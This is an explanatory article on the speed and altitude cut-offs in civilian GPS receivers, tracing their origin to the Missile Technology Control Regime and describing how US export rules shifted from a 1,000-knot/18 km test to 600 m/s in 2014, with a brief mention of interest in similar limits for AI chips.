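# Speed and altitude limits in civilian GPS receivers, and what they show about limits built into AI chips

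## What is the GPS speed and altitude limit, and why does it sit in the receiver?

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a satellite navigation system that the United States government owns and the US Space Force operates. Anyone with a receiver can use it for free. Many civilian receivers stop reporting position when they compute a speed above 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second, or 1,850 km/h), an altitude above 18 km (about 60,000 feet), or both at once. Few owners ever reach the limit, since even an airliner cruises at roughly half that speed and two-thirds of that height. The limit is aimed at missiles, and a ballistic missile exceeds both figures on its way up. Engineers and hobbyists usually call it the "CoCom limit", after a Cold War committee on export controls, but "receiver limit" is a safer name because the committee's role is open to question.

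The GPS receiver limit is a built-in limit, a restriction on what a device can do that its maker puts in the device itself. Such limits have attracted new interest because some people who work on AI policy want similar limits in the chips that train and run AI systems. The GPS limit has been in use for about three decades, long enough to examine how it has worked.

Receivers behave differently at the cut-off depending on the model. Trimble, an American maker of surveying equipment, tells owners of its R7 receiver that they will lose immediate access to satellite measurements and navigation results if the computed velocity exceeds 1,000 knots or the computed altitude exceeds 18,000 m. The receiver then resets repeatedly until it is back within the limits.

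Some receivers from the Canadian company NovAtel react more drastically. NovAtel's *RXSTATUS*, the reference page for a status message, lists "export restriction" among the receiver's fatal errors, next to faulty memory and invalid firmware (the software stored in a device that runs its hardware). On any of these errors, the receiver idles all its channels, turns off the antenna and disables its radio hardware. For the export restriction error, NovAtel's *Examining the RXSTATUS Log* advises the owner only to slow down, and adds that only a reset will clear the error.

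Some versions of the limit are milder. The *AG-STAR User Manual*, which covers a NovAtel receiver for farm vehicles, lists the cut-off among the status codes that explain why a position may be missing or unreliable, alongside common problems such as too few satellite observations. When a customer posting as JEKTech asked about the limits on a module made by Quectel, the company's representative said that past the limits the module had tended to find its position for a few seconds and then lose it for a few seconds.

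### How a receiver computes position and speed

GPS has at least 24 working satellites, about 20,200 km above the Earth. Each one carries an atomic clock and continuously broadcasts a timing code, along with data that a receiver uses to work out the satellite's position. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it until it lines up with the incoming signal. The shift gives the signal's travel time, which the U.S. Coast Guard's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Overview* describes as the direct measure of the apparent distance to the satellite. A radio signal covers 20,200 km in about 67 thousandths of a second, and a timing error of one millionth of a second puts the distance out by 300 m.

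This creates a difficulty, because an ordinary receiver has no atomic clock. Its clock is wrong by some unknown amount, and the same error gets into every distance it measures. Engineers therefore call the measured distances pseudoranges. For satellite number *i*, the pseudorange is

ρᵢ = √[(xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²] + c·b

where (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The satellite's position comes from the broadcast. That leaves four unknowns, x, y, z and b, and so the receiver needs four such equations. This is why, in Penn State's *The Navigation Solution*, a page of university course notes, a receiver working alone always needs at least four satellites.

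The receiver then converts x, y and z into latitude, longitude and height, so every full position fix includes altitude. That altitude is accurate enough to check against a threshold of 18,000 m. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2020) puts the vertical error of a well-designed civilian receiver at 5 m or better, 95% of the time.

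A receiver can measure its speed from the Doppler shift, which is more direct than comparing one position with the next. The signal arrives at a slightly higher frequency than the satellite sent when the receiver and satellite approach each other, and at a slightly lower one when they move apart. The same effect changes the pitch of a passing siren. Receivers have to account for this shift anyway. TU Delft's *Reader on GPS positioning* explains that each signal arrives with an unknown delay and an unknown Doppler shift, and a receiver has to match both before it can follow the signal.

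The shift is useful because, in the words of Penn State's *Doppler Shift*, it is "nearly proportional" to the range rate, the speed at which the distance to the satellite is changing. Roughly,

Doppler shift ≈ −(range rate) / (wavelength)

The main civilian signal has a frequency of 1,575.42 MHz and a wavelength of about 19 cm. A receiver moving straight towards a satellite at 515 m/s picks up a signal about 2,700 Hz higher than a stationary receiver in the same place. The satellites also move, at nearly 4 km/s, but the receiver can calculate their effect on the frequency from the orbit data and subtract it. Range rates from four satellites give the three components of the receiver's velocity and the drift of its clock, much as four pseudoranges give its position and clock error.

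An ordinary receiver already computes speed and altitude, so the limit adds only a comparison at the end. Inventek Systems' *What does the GPS firmware do with the acceleration / speed*, a maker's answer to a customer's question, describes a check that the firmware runs before it reports a location. The firmware stops output if the speed is above 1,000 knots while the altitude is above 60,000 feet, or if the speed exceeds 600 m/s at any altitude.

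Trimble's R7 applies its limit when it exceeds either the speed or the altitude threshold, while Inventek's receiver must exceed both. A weather balloon drifting at an altitude of 30 km is far above the altitude threshold but well below the speed threshold, so it would trigger the R7's limit but not Inventek's.

### Why the satellites cannot do the job

GPS satellites transmit a signal that receivers pick up without sending anything back. The textbook *Understanding GPS* calls it a passive system for the user. Nobody has to register, log in or request a position. The Department of Defense describes the number of possible users as unlimited, and TU Delft cites an estimate of 3.6 billion GPS-capable devices in 2015, most of them smartphones. The operator has no list of these devices and receives no message if one starts to climb at the speed of a rocket.

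The operator has other controls, but they can't single out particular users. It can degrade the civilian broadcast, as the United States did until 2000, but then fishing boats and missiles get the same poor signal. The military can also jam reception over a region, which affects every receiver there.

Encryption is more selective. The satellites broadcast both a civilian signal and encrypted military signals. Any receiver can use the civilian signal because its codes are public, but only the US military, its allies and other approved users have the equipment and keys to use the military signals. However, encrypting the military signals does not restrict what people do with the civilian one, so an airline and a missile engineer with the same commercial receiver get the same service.

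Redesigning the civilian signal around a restriction would also conflict with the U.S. Department of Defense's commitment to backward compatibility. A receiver from 1993, if it still works, still gets a signal that meets the commitments made that year. The document that sets out this commitment refers readers to the published interface specifications for the information needed to design and build civilian receivers. It also describes the receiver characteristics that its performance figures assume, but it imposes none of these on manufacturers as minimum requirements. The United States has run the civilian service as an open utility, publishing the signal specifications and leaving the equipment to others.

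Enforcing a rule against one kind of use requires some information about that use. A GPS receiver calculates its own speed and altitude, but the operator never receives them because GPS was designed without a return link. Unless one is added, a limit based on speed or altitude has to sit in the receiver. It is also easy to implement there, since the check takes only a few lines of firmware and needs no extra sensor, server connection or secret key.

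One drawback of this design is that a receiver can compute its speed and altitude but not the purpose of the flight. Research rockets and satellites on their way to orbit cross both thresholds just as missiles do, while weapons that fly low and slow reach neither. Another drawback is that the limit depends entirely on the people who write the firmware. The tracking electronics can often handle speeds well beyond 515 m/s, so a receiver without the check may keep working. Receivers also don't signal to the US government, which operates the satellites, whether they have the limit, so it cannot use the satellites to find out how many do or to switch the limit on in those that don't.

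### Export controls as the lever

The United States cannot deny the open GPS signal to a particular user, but it can control the export of receivers. An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods or technology abroad, often to a named buyer and for a stated purpose. Whether a company needs one depends on the product, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

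The State Department licenses exports of military items, which are on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian items that also have military uses, which are on the Commerce Control List. Manufacturers generally face tighter rules and a smaller market for an item on the Munitions List.

The national lists are based on two international arrangements. The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to coordinate their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), formed in 1987, is an informal agreement among states to restrict exports that would help others build missiles. In both, the members agreed on what to control and then applied the controls through their own laws. Neither arrangement was established by treaty, and neither issued licences.

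Export control lists often describe goods by their technical performance, so a number in a regulation can become a number in firmware. If a list covers receivers that work above a certain speed, a manufacturer can design its receiver to stop working at that speed, so that the list doesn't cover it, and sell it with less paperwork. In such a case the law regulates the export, and the manufacturer chooses to put a limit in the firmware to avoid the controls. A cautious manufacturer may set a stricter limit than the one on the list.

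Manufacturers disagree about which authority is behind the limit. Trimble explains it under the heading "COCOM limits", but says the US Department of Commerce requires all exportable GPS products to contain performance limitations. Trimble's *Use and care, Cocom limits*, from the manual of a receiver for construction sites, uses almost the same wording. Inventek Systems instead writes of "ITAR limits", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department rules that contain the Munitions List. The AG-STAR manual mentions only export licensing restrictions. When JEKTech asked for a module without the altitude limit, Quectel's representative guessed that the limit came from an international convention.

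These explanations refer to different departments and different bodies of law, and CoCom had been defunct for years when Trimble released the R7. The manuals are good evidence of what the receivers do, but much weaker evidence of what the law requires. Trimble's claim about "all exportable GPS products" in particular needs checking against the regulations.

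## Where did 1,000 knots and 18 km come from?

The manufacturers' manuals give the two figures but not the reasoning behind them. The fullest account of their origin is a short text that a NASA engineer posted to an early internet newsgroup during a discussion of whether GPS had such limits. According to the text, the American GPS industry proposed the figures to the governments of the MTCR, and CoCom's rules for receivers covered other things. The engineer had copied the text from a photocopy whose source he didn't know. He found it believable but couldn't tell how old it was or whether the rules in it still applied.

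### The 1991 account

The photocopied text appears to date from about September 1991, because it describes CoCom rules due on 1 September 1991 as still to come in one sentence and already in force in another. The unnamed author wrote of "our understanding" of what the MTCR governments had decided, which suggests the author was in the industry or close to it.

American GPS companies had good reason to care about export rules that year. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) estimate that 50 to 60% of the industry's exports had needed an individually approved licence, in *The Global Positioning System*, a study by the research institute RAND for the White House. The companies feared that foreign competitors with fewer restrictions were gaining an advantage. While working on this problem, a group of the American companies formed the U.S. GPS Industry Council.

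The Gulf War had meanwhile shown that commercial receivers were useful to an army. The US military had too few receivers of its own, so it bought about 13,000 civilian ones from two American companies, Trimble and Magellan. Close to 90% of the GPS receivers used in the war were commercial models.

According to the photocopy, governments were revising three sets of controls on GPS equipment at about the same time. Under the old Commerce Department rule, a receiver was exempt from individual licensing only if it used just the civilian signal and had no decryption, no caesium clock and no null-steering antenna. (Military users value null-steering antennas because they reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer.) The new CoCom rules kept only two of these tests, applying stricter licensing to receivers that used encryption or decryption, or that had a null-steering antenna. Neither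 the old rule nor the new ones included a test for speed or altitude.

The two figures appear under the MTCR instead. The industry had talked with representatives of the MTCR's member governments and proposed speed and altitude thresholds to separate receivers for normal commercial use from those that could guide ballistic missiles. The author understood that the governments had included 515 m/s and 18 km in their criteria, and expected them to settle the timetable by the end of the year.

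The third set of controls was the US Munitions List. Martin Faga, an Assistant Secretary of the Air Force, announced a ruling on which receivers counted as military equipment, and the author believed that this ruling was also based on the industry's position.

### Checking the account against official texts

The MTCR lists the equipment it controls in an annex, first dated 16 April 1987. *Equipment and Technology Annex* (1987), a copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, has no entry for GPS and no speed or altitude figure for receivers. Its avionics section covers equipment "specially designed or modified" for rockets or unmanned aircraft, so a receiver designed for surveyors would arguably have fallen outside it, even if it could have worked well in a missile.

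By July 1994 the list had changed. The annex of that date, which accompanies the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993), has an entry for GPS and similar satellite receivers capable of providing navigation information at speeds above 515 m/s and at altitudes above 18 km. Under the annex's definitions, equipment can be "capable of" a use even if nobody configured or modified it for that use. The heading above the entry still refers to equipment designed or modified for missiles, although under the annex such equipment can have other uses too. The governments had therefore shifted some way towards controlling receivers by their capability rather than their intended use.

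The annex gives the same figures as the photocopy but joins them with "and", so it covers only receivers that work beyond both thresholds at once. The photocopy lists the thresholds as separate numbered points, with neither "and" nor "or". An engineer who had seen only a list like that could easily have read each threshold as a separate limit, though there is no direct evidence that the stricter versions began this way.

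The RAND study by Pace and colleagues supports the photocopy's date of September 1991 for the change in US export rules. It lists encryption devices and null-steering antennas among the items that stayed under strict control. After the change, companies could ship 80% of their GPS receivers and products without an individual licence. The study's account of the rules mentions no speed or altitude threshold, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the industry proposed the figures.

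There is therefore a strong case that the figures came from the MTCR. It is plausible but unconfirmed that the industry suggested them. The photocopy is right about the details that can be checked against other documents, but a writer from the industry would have had a reason to exaggerate its influence. The two annexes show only that the figures were added between 1987 and 1994, not who suggested them.

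The limits are round numbers in knots and feet, the units that pilots use, whereas the metric values are approximations (1,000 knots is 514.4 m/s and 60,000 feet is 18.3 km). This is a small clue that 1,000 knots may have been chosen as a simple line above ordinary air traffic, since there is no particular reason that calculating a missile's speed from its range would give that figure.

The NASA engineer also wrote in his newsgroup post that his team's Trimble receivers had come with software limits of 400 m/s and 20 km, which the team had removed after signing a promise not to export the receivers. He didn't say when they bought them. If it was before September 1991, manufacturers were already building in limits, perhaps under an earlier rule or out of caution, and the industry's proposal would have adapted an existing practice.

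### How CoCom may have got the credit

The US government traces the speed control to the MTCR. The Office of Space Commerce's *US export controls GPS GNSS equipment* (2022), a set of slides for exporters, presents the control on fast airborne receivers as an example of how the United States carries out its MTCR commitments. The slides give the threshold as 600 m/s because the rule has changed since the 1990s.

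The limit's purpose also fits the MTCR better than CoCom. CoCom's main target, the Soviet Union, had built its nuclear missiles without GPS and, as Pace and colleagues observe, did not need it. The MTCR's targets included countries with much less experience of guiding missiles. Cutting off GPS navigation in a fast-climbing rocket would have done little to hinder the Soviet Union, but it could plausibly have hindered a newer missile programme.

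No source records how the name "CoCom limit" began, but the overlap between the rules probably explains it. Companies dealt with the CoCom and MTCR changes at the same time, and CoCom was much older. The Commerce Department also put both sets of controls into the same regulations, so an exporter looking up a product had little reason to care which body had agreed on a particular entry. In May 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994) updated the Commerce Control List to match changes that CoCom had agreed before it dissolved on 31 March. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2003) later amended the same regulations to follow the MTCR.

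The Munitions List put the two kinds of test even closer together. *U.S. Satellite Export Policy Report Retains GPS Restrictions*, an article in the trade magazine Inside GNSS, reproduces an older version of the list's entry for GPS receivers. The entry's first criterion is encryption or decryption, the kind of test that the photocopy attributes to CoCom. The second is the ability to produce navigation results above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more. Someone who knew that CoCom was behind the first could easily have assumed that it was behind the second too.

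### Why speed picks out ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile burns its engine for a short time and then coasts to its target like a thrown stone. Its speed and direction at burnout, the moment the engine stops, therefore largely determine how far it goes.

The simplest calculation ignores the air, treats the ground as flat and starts the coasting flight at ground level. Suppose a missile begins to coast at speed v and at an angle θ above the horizontal. Its upward speed is v sin θ, and gravity, g, takes 2v sin θ / g seconds to bring it back to the ground. Meanwhile it moves forward at v cos θ. Multiplying the time by the forward speed gives the range:

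R = v² sin(2θ) / g

The range is greatest at an angle of 45 degrees, where sin(2θ) equals 1, and so

maximum range = v² / g

With g at 9.81 m/s², a missile that reaches 515 m/s can travel at most about 27 km, and air resistance shortens that distance. The main MTCR threshold is a missile that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. The same formula gives a speed of about 1,700 m/s for that range, more than three times the limit in a civilian receiver. Range rises with the square of speed, so tripling the speed multiplies the range by nine.

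A real 300 km missile needs slightly less speed because it doesn't start coasting at ground level. If its engine burns out 30 km up and about 30 km downrange, roughly 1,500 m/s is enough to take it 290 km. That is still far above 515 m/s, so the simplifications don't affect the main result.

Speed is a good test for ballistic missiles because they can't travel far without it. Changing the launch angle can't extend the range beyond the maximum for a given speed, so any ballistic missile that goes much further than 27 km has to pass 515 m/s during its flight. An aircraft or a cruise missile can cover thousands of kilometres at a much lower speed, because its engine keeps running and its wings hold it up.

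### What the altitude figure adds

The table compares the thresholds with approximate speeds and heights for several kinds of vehicle. The missile values come from the calculation above.

| Vehicle | Speed | Height | Above 515 m/s? | Above 18 km? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 250 m/s | 11 km | No | No |
| Fighter flying at twice the speed of sound | 600 m/s | 15 km | Yes | No |
| Weather balloon | Under 50 m/s | 30 km | No | Yes |
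| Subsonic cruise missile | 240 m/s | Under 100 m | No | No |
| 300 km ballistic missile at burnout | 1,500 m/s | 30 km | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite in low orbit | 7,700 m/s | 400 km | Yes | Yes |

Only the ballistic missile and the satellite exceed both figures. Adding an altitude condition to the speed condition makes the limit more lenient, because it exempts fast aircraft that stay below 18 km. In 1991 these included Concorde, which cruised at about 600 m/s and flew no higher than about 60,000 feet. It would have been affected by a limit based on speed alone, but not by one that required both conditions. This may be a coincidence, as no known record of the negotiations mentions Concorde.

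The altitude condition also exempts some short-range rockets. At the 45-degree angle that gives the greatest range, the highest point of the simplified flight is a quarter of the range. A rocket therefore needs a range of about 72 km to rise above 18 km. This raises the range at which the limit begins to matter from 27 km to 72 km, still far short of 300 km.

In principle, a longer-range missile could stay below the altitude threshold by flying a flatter path. To cover 300 km without rising above 18 km, it would have to launch at an angle of about 13 degrees and a speed of about 2,550 m/s, which is about 50% faster than on the most efficient path. It would also spend the whole flight in the denser part of the atmosphere, where drag and heating are severe, so few designers would choose this path just to keep a civilian receiver working.

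The altitude condition makes a bigger difference to when the receiver stops. Suppose a missile accelerates steadily for 60 seconds until it reaches 1,500 m/s at a height of 30 km. It passes 515 m/s after about 21 seconds, at a height of 3 or 4 km, and passes 18 km after about 46 seconds. A receiver limited by speed alone would be off for almost the last two-thirds of the burn, while one that stops only when both limits are exceeded would be off for about the last quarter. Real missiles don't accelerate so evenly, so these times are only a rough guide.

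But the last quarter matters a lot, because the guidance system has to stop the engine at the right speed. For a 300 km missile, the simple formula implies that an error of 1 m/s at burnout moves the point of impact by about 350 m. A rule that disables the receiver only when both limits are exceeded leaves it working for most of the climb, but shuts it off when an accurate speed measurement would be most useful.

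Altitude alone would be a poor test, since it would also disable receivers on weather balloons. A receiver that stops working when either limit is crossed therefore can't be used for some harmless purposes, even though the speed limit alone would stop it in any ballistic missile with a range much beyond 27 km.

Cruise missiles are a more serious gap, because any speed or altitude threshold low enough to stop the subsonic ones would also stop civilian aircraft. The 1994 annex covered them in a separate clause on receivers designed or modified for unmanned aircraft that meet the 300 km and 500 kg threshold.

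The limit also applies to space rockets. In 1993 the U.S. Government acknowledged that their technology was "virtually identical" to that of ballistic missiles. The MTCR's guidelines were not meant to impede national space programmes, and the annex allowed governments to export receivers as part of a satellite or a crewed aircraft. Officials had to weigh each application to export other listed receivers separately, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes and any assurances about how the receiver would be used.

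## What does the law require, and how has it changed?

American export rules sort GPS receivers into classes, and a receiver's class determines whether a company needs a licence to export it. Until 2014, one of the dividing lines was an altitude of 60,000 feet combined with a speed of 1,000 knots. Today it is a speed of 600 m/s, about 1,170 knots, and it applies only to receivers designed or modified for airborne use. Neither the old rule nor the current one requires manufacturers to make receivers shut down above these limits.

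### The old test needed both speed and altitude

The old test stood in Category XV(c) of the Munitions List, in the part on spacecraft. A copy of the eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* from February 2013 gives the paragraph in full (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations). It covered receivers built for military use, and also any other GPS receiver with at least one of these features:

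- a design for encrypting or decrypting the military signal
- a design for navigating above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more
- a null-steering antenna, or a design for use with one
- a design for unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km

All other GPS equipment fell to the Commerce Department.

The second feature joins its speed and altitude thresholds with "and", so it covered only receivers that worked beyond both at once. The Export Administration Regulations' *Category 7* (2001), the chapter of the Commerce Control List on navigation equipment, repeats the four features in the same wording, in a note that directs exporters of such receivers to the State Department. The MTCR's 1994 annex also uses "and". A receiver that stops working at either threshold, like Trimble's R7, is therefore more restricted than these texts required.

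The American version, Category XV(c) of the Munitions List, also differed from the MTCR's in covering receivers "designed for" results beyond the thresholds. The MTCR used the broader phrase "capable of", but under a heading about equipment for missiles. Category XV(c) had no such heading, so a receiver for a scientific rocket could count as a munition simply because it was designed to work beyond the speed and altitude thresholds.

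According to Inside GNSS, a foreign company that builds an American munitions item into its own product needs a further US licence to re-export it, even if the product is commercial. A maker of receiver modules classed as munitions would have had to pass that requirement on to every foreign customer. Ordinary receivers fell under the Commerce Department's entry 7A994, a catch-all for navigation and aviation electronics not listed elsewhere. In 2001 that entry was controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exports under it needed a licence for only a few destinations.

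### The change to 600 m/s

The U.S. State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) removed the old test. The rule is dated 13 May, and most of it took effect on 10 November. It was mainly about satellites. In 1999 Congress had put all satellites on the Munitions List and taken away the president's power to remove them. Congress returned that power in the defence act for 2013, and the department then rewrote the whole spacecraft category.

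Companies that commented on the draft asked about the speed and altitude test for receivers. The State Department dropped the test, saying it had been "updated based upon the MTCR Annex". Entry 7A105 of the Commerce Control List now covered receivers that were designed or modified for airborne applications and could navigate at more than 600 m/s. The other three features stayed in Category XV(c) for the time being. In 2016 the State Department moved military receivers to Category XII, which covers fire control and guidance equipment.

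The change therefore moved civilian receivers that had failed the speed and altitude test to a less burdensome regulator. It also redefined which receivers count as fast and which as ordinary.

The new limit is stricter for rockets. By the simple range formula, a missile that reaches 600 m/s can travel at most about 37 km, compared with about 72 km for one that stays within the old pair of thresholds. If a missile accelerates steadily to 1,500 m/s in 60 seconds, a receiver that stops at 600 m/s would shut off after 24 seconds, at a height of about 5 km. A receiver that stops only when it exceeds both old thresholds would work for about 46 seconds.

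The old test did not cover a receiver on a fighter flying at 650 m/s and 15 km, because the fighter was too low, but that receiver now exceeds the speed threshold. The change does not affect balloons. The new wording is more lenient for vehicles flying above 18 km at between 515 and 600 m/s, but few vehicles spend much time in that range.

### Why did the MTCR change its figures?

The MTCR changed its annex between July 1994, when the old figures were in force, and May 2014, when the State Department referred to the update. American copies of the annex don't date the change more precisely. The Munitions List's section of MTCR entries still gave 515 m/s and 18 km in 2013, but the section was badly out of date. Its cross-reference for fast receivers pointed to Category XV(d)(2), which by then covered radiation-hardened chips.

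The State Department gave no reason for the new figures beyond the MTCR's update. One possible reason is Concorde, which the old test exempted only because of its altitude condition. Without that condition, a receiver for Concorde would have exceeded the 515 m/s limit on every Atlantic flight. Raising the limit to 600 m/s, about Concorde's cruising speed, would have roughly restored the exemption. Britain and France, Concorde's home countries, were also in a position to ask for this, because both were among the MTCR's seven founding members and the members take all decisions by consensus (MTCR, 2017).

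This explanation has several problems. A GPS receiver measures speed over the ground, so a modest tailwind would have pushed Concorde past 600 m/s. Anyone trying to protect it would probably have set a higher threshold. The annex already allowed governments to export receivers as part of a crewed aircraft, or as spare parts for one, so Concorde had little need for a special threshold. Concorde also retired in 2003, so if the change came later, no supersonic airliner was left in service to protect.

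A simpler possibility is that the governments wanted the limit to apply earlier in a rocket's climb. The altitude condition had let a receiver work for most of a missile's engine burn. Removing it would have brought more fast aircraft under the limit, and a somewhat higher speed threshold would have reduced that side effect. The choice of 600 m/s fits this explanation a little better. It is a round number in metric units, as the old threshold was in knots, which suggests that a committee picked a convenient figure. This is only an inference, and Concorde may have come up in the discussion.

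The MTCR has since revised its entry on satellite navigation receivers. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2023) lists the entry among those with newly agreed changes. The revision had not changed the speed in American law by July 2026, when the US Munitions List still set it at 600 m/s.

### The rules today

An exporter checks the Munitions List first and then the Commerce Control List. *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022), a set of slides from the Office of Space Commerce, lists the entries that matter for receivers and traces the speed control to the MTCR. The table gives the Commerce entries as of March 2022 and the Munitions List entry as of July 2026.

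| Entry | List | Receivers covered |
|---|---|---|
| XII(d)(2) | Munitions List | Specially designed for military applications, for the encrypted GPS signals, for certain advanced anti-jam antennas, or for rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km |
| 7A105 | Commerce | Designed or modified for missiles; or designed or modified for airborne use and able to navigate above 600 m/s, decrypt secure government signals or resist jamming |
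| 7A005 | Commerce | Using a decryption algorithm made for government use, or an antenna system that adapts to block interference |
| 9A515.x | Commerce | Made for spacecraft |
| 7A994 | Commerce | Most other commercial receivers |

Speed no longer determines whether a receiver is a munition. In the July 2026 edition of the eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, the receiver paragraph uses 600 m/s only as a condition for the label "MT", which marks items that the MTCR also controls. A receiver specially designed for military applications is on the list regardless of speed. The paragraph gives no altitude figure. Its wording matches Kim's 2022 summary almost exactly, except that it now calls the encrypted GPS service the "protected" positioning service instead of the "precise" one.

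A note to 7A105 exempts equipment for commercial, civil or safety-of-life services from the tests for decryption and jamming resistance, but not from the speed test. An airborne receiver that works at 650 m/s is therefore covered even if its maker sells it only to scientists. For items that the Commerce Department controls for missile reasons, companies also cannot use licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let them ship many other controlled goods without applying each time.

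Receivers for spacecraft are easier to export because they are eligible for an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which allows exports to 37 US allies without an individual licence if the exporter meets the exception's conditions. Commercial receivers in 7A994 seldom need a licence. In all these cases, the exporter must still avoid embargoed countries and prohibited buyers and uses.

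The European Union divides the work in a similar way. Its members share a common list of civilian goods with military uses, but under the regulation in force in 2014, responsibility for deciding on export authorisations "lies with national authorities" (European Union, 2014). EU countries that belong to the MTCR have agreed to apply the same annex as the United States, so a fast airborne receiver should face much the same test in France as in the United States.

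### A licence rule, not an order to shut down

These provisions determine which exports need a government licence. Many descriptions of the "CoCom limit" treat it instead as a rule about what every receiver must do, like the law that requires seat belts in every new car, but the texts don't support that.

Category XV(c) required companies to get the State Department's permission to export a receiver that worked above 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots. 7A105 similarly requires permission to export airborne receivers that work above 600 m/s. A company breaks such a rule by exporting a receiver without the required licence, not by building it or selling it to an American customer who keeps it in the country. This is consistent with the NASA engineer's account that his team removed the limits from its Trimble receivers after promising not to export them.

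The old paragraph did include one instruction about the product itself. It concerned receivers for the P-code, a more precise GPS signal that the military could encrypt without warning. Defense Department policy required every such receiver presented for export to carry a notice that the government might switch the signal off, and the paragraph gave the exact words. So when officials wanted something attached to a receiver, they wrote it into the regulation, but the paragraph contains no instruction to stop reporting position at a given speed.

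Trimble's claim that the Commerce Department requires performance limits in "all exportable GPS products" is wrong if taken literally. A company could apply for a licence to export a receiver without them, and the speed and altitude test was in the State Department's rules until 2014. But the claim is close to the truth as practical advice to customers. A company that sells millions of receivers can't apply for a licence for each sale, so for its purposes an exportable product is one that needs no individual licence.

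That is probably why manufacturers add the limit. If the firmware stops producing results beyond the thresholds, the maker can argue that the receiver is not "designed for" producing them and so falls outside the class. The evidence for this motive is indirect but good. The cut-offs in many receivers match the figures in the regulations, and several manuals mention export rules. No provision in the texts discussed here gives manufacturers another reason to choose those numbers.

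It is less clear that a firmware limit should count under the newer wording, which covers receivers "capable of" navigating above 600 m/s. A receiver's electronics may be able to follow the signals at that speed while a few lines of code suppress the output. The wording of 7A105 that Kim reproduces doesn't settle whether such a receiver is "capable" if someone can remove the code. For rockets, the Munitions List explicitly requires exporters to work out range independently of "operational restrictions" and other external constraints, so a promise to fly a rocket only a short distance doesn't reduce the range that counts. The receiver paragraph has no equivalent sentence, which gives manufacturers some room to rely on firmware, though a cautious manufacturer would still want to make the limit hard to remove.

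A receiver outside the class, such as a phone chip with an ordinary speed limit, can still need an export licence if the customer is a missile programme. Under the MTCR's guidelines, governments require a licence for an unlisted item if they have told the exporter that it may be intended for a missile that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose has to notify the authorities.

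### Four receivers under both sets of rules

In these examples, each receiver is civilian, uses only the public signal and has an ordinary antenna. The phone chip stops working when it is both moving faster than 515 m/s and above 18 km. The balloon tracker works at any altitude but stops above 515 m/s. The rocket receiver works at up to 700 m/s at any altitude, and the satellite receiver works at orbital speed.

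| Receiver | Old text | Present text |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | Commerce, 7A994 | Commerce, 7A994 |
| Balloon tracker | Commerce, 7A994 | Commerce, 7A994 |
| Rocket receiver | Munitions List, XV(c) | Commerce, 7A105 |
| Satellite receiver | Munitions List, XV(c) | Commerce, 9A515.x |

The old text excluded the phone chip because of its firmware limit. Under the present text, the chip would probably be outside 7A105 even without a limit, because nobody designed it for airborne use. A phone company therefore has less legal reason to include the limit than it did before 2014. If a company adapts the chip for a drone, however, the drone version is airborne equipment. It could fall under 7A105, because a limit that acts only above 18 km still lets it navigate at 700 m/s at lower altitudes. The firmware that Inventek described addresses both versions of the law, because it keeps the old pair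 of thresholds and adds a cut-off at 600 m/s at any altitude.

A balloon tracker has to work at 30 km or more, which neither text restricts. It stays in the ordinary class because its receiver has a speed limit. Without that limit, the receiver could have produced results beyond both old thresholds, and it would exceed the present threshold too, even though no balloon will ever carry it at 600 m/s. The classification depends on the receiver's abilities and design, not on the speed of the intended flight.

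The old text put the rocket receiver on the Munitions List because it worked above both the speed and altitude thresholds. The rocket itself might never have exceeded both at once. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket that reaches 700 m/s near the ground and coasts straight up slows to about 370 m/s by 18 km. A version of the receiver that stopped working at 18 km would have fallen outside the old speed and altitude test, but 7A105 would cover it today because altitude no longer matters.

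The rocket receiver would return to the Munitions List if its maker specially designed it for military use, or for a rocket that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The list exempts hobbyists' model and high-power rockets that meet certain conditions, including having no active controls, such as GPS. Using even an ordinary receiver to steer such a rocket can therefore make the rocket itself a controlled item.

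**Satellite receiver.** A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,700 m/s, far above the limit in either version of the speed test. Yet its receiver now faces looser export rules than the rocket receiver, which travels at less than a tenth of that speed. The satellite receiver comes under the spacecraft entry and can go to 37 allied countries without an individual licence, an exception that isn't available for the rocket receiver. The rules differ because the receivers have different purposes, although the State Department wrote in 2014 that it preferred to control items by their capability and, on that principle, refused to exempt amateur satellites from the Munitions List.

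## How did manufacturers build the limit in?

Manufacturers who wanted to keep their receivers out of the controlled classes added a speed and altitude check at the end of the navigation calculation. Some receivers stop when either limit is exceeded and others only when both are, and what stopping involves also varies by manufacturer. Many receivers also have lower altitude ceilings unrelated to export law, which owners easily mistake for the "CoCom limit".

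### The check in the firmware

Inventek Systems once built a customer a version of its receiver that works up to 135,000 feet (about 41 km). According to Inventek, the receiver first passes its measurements through a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next position from the last position and velocity, then corrects the prediction with the new measurements. The filter rejects solutions above certain limits, and Inventek raised those limits for this customer. The export check comes after the filter, and Inventek did not change it.

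A position can therefore fail at the filter's limits or, after that, at the export check. Someone who sees only a blank screen can't tell which caused it.

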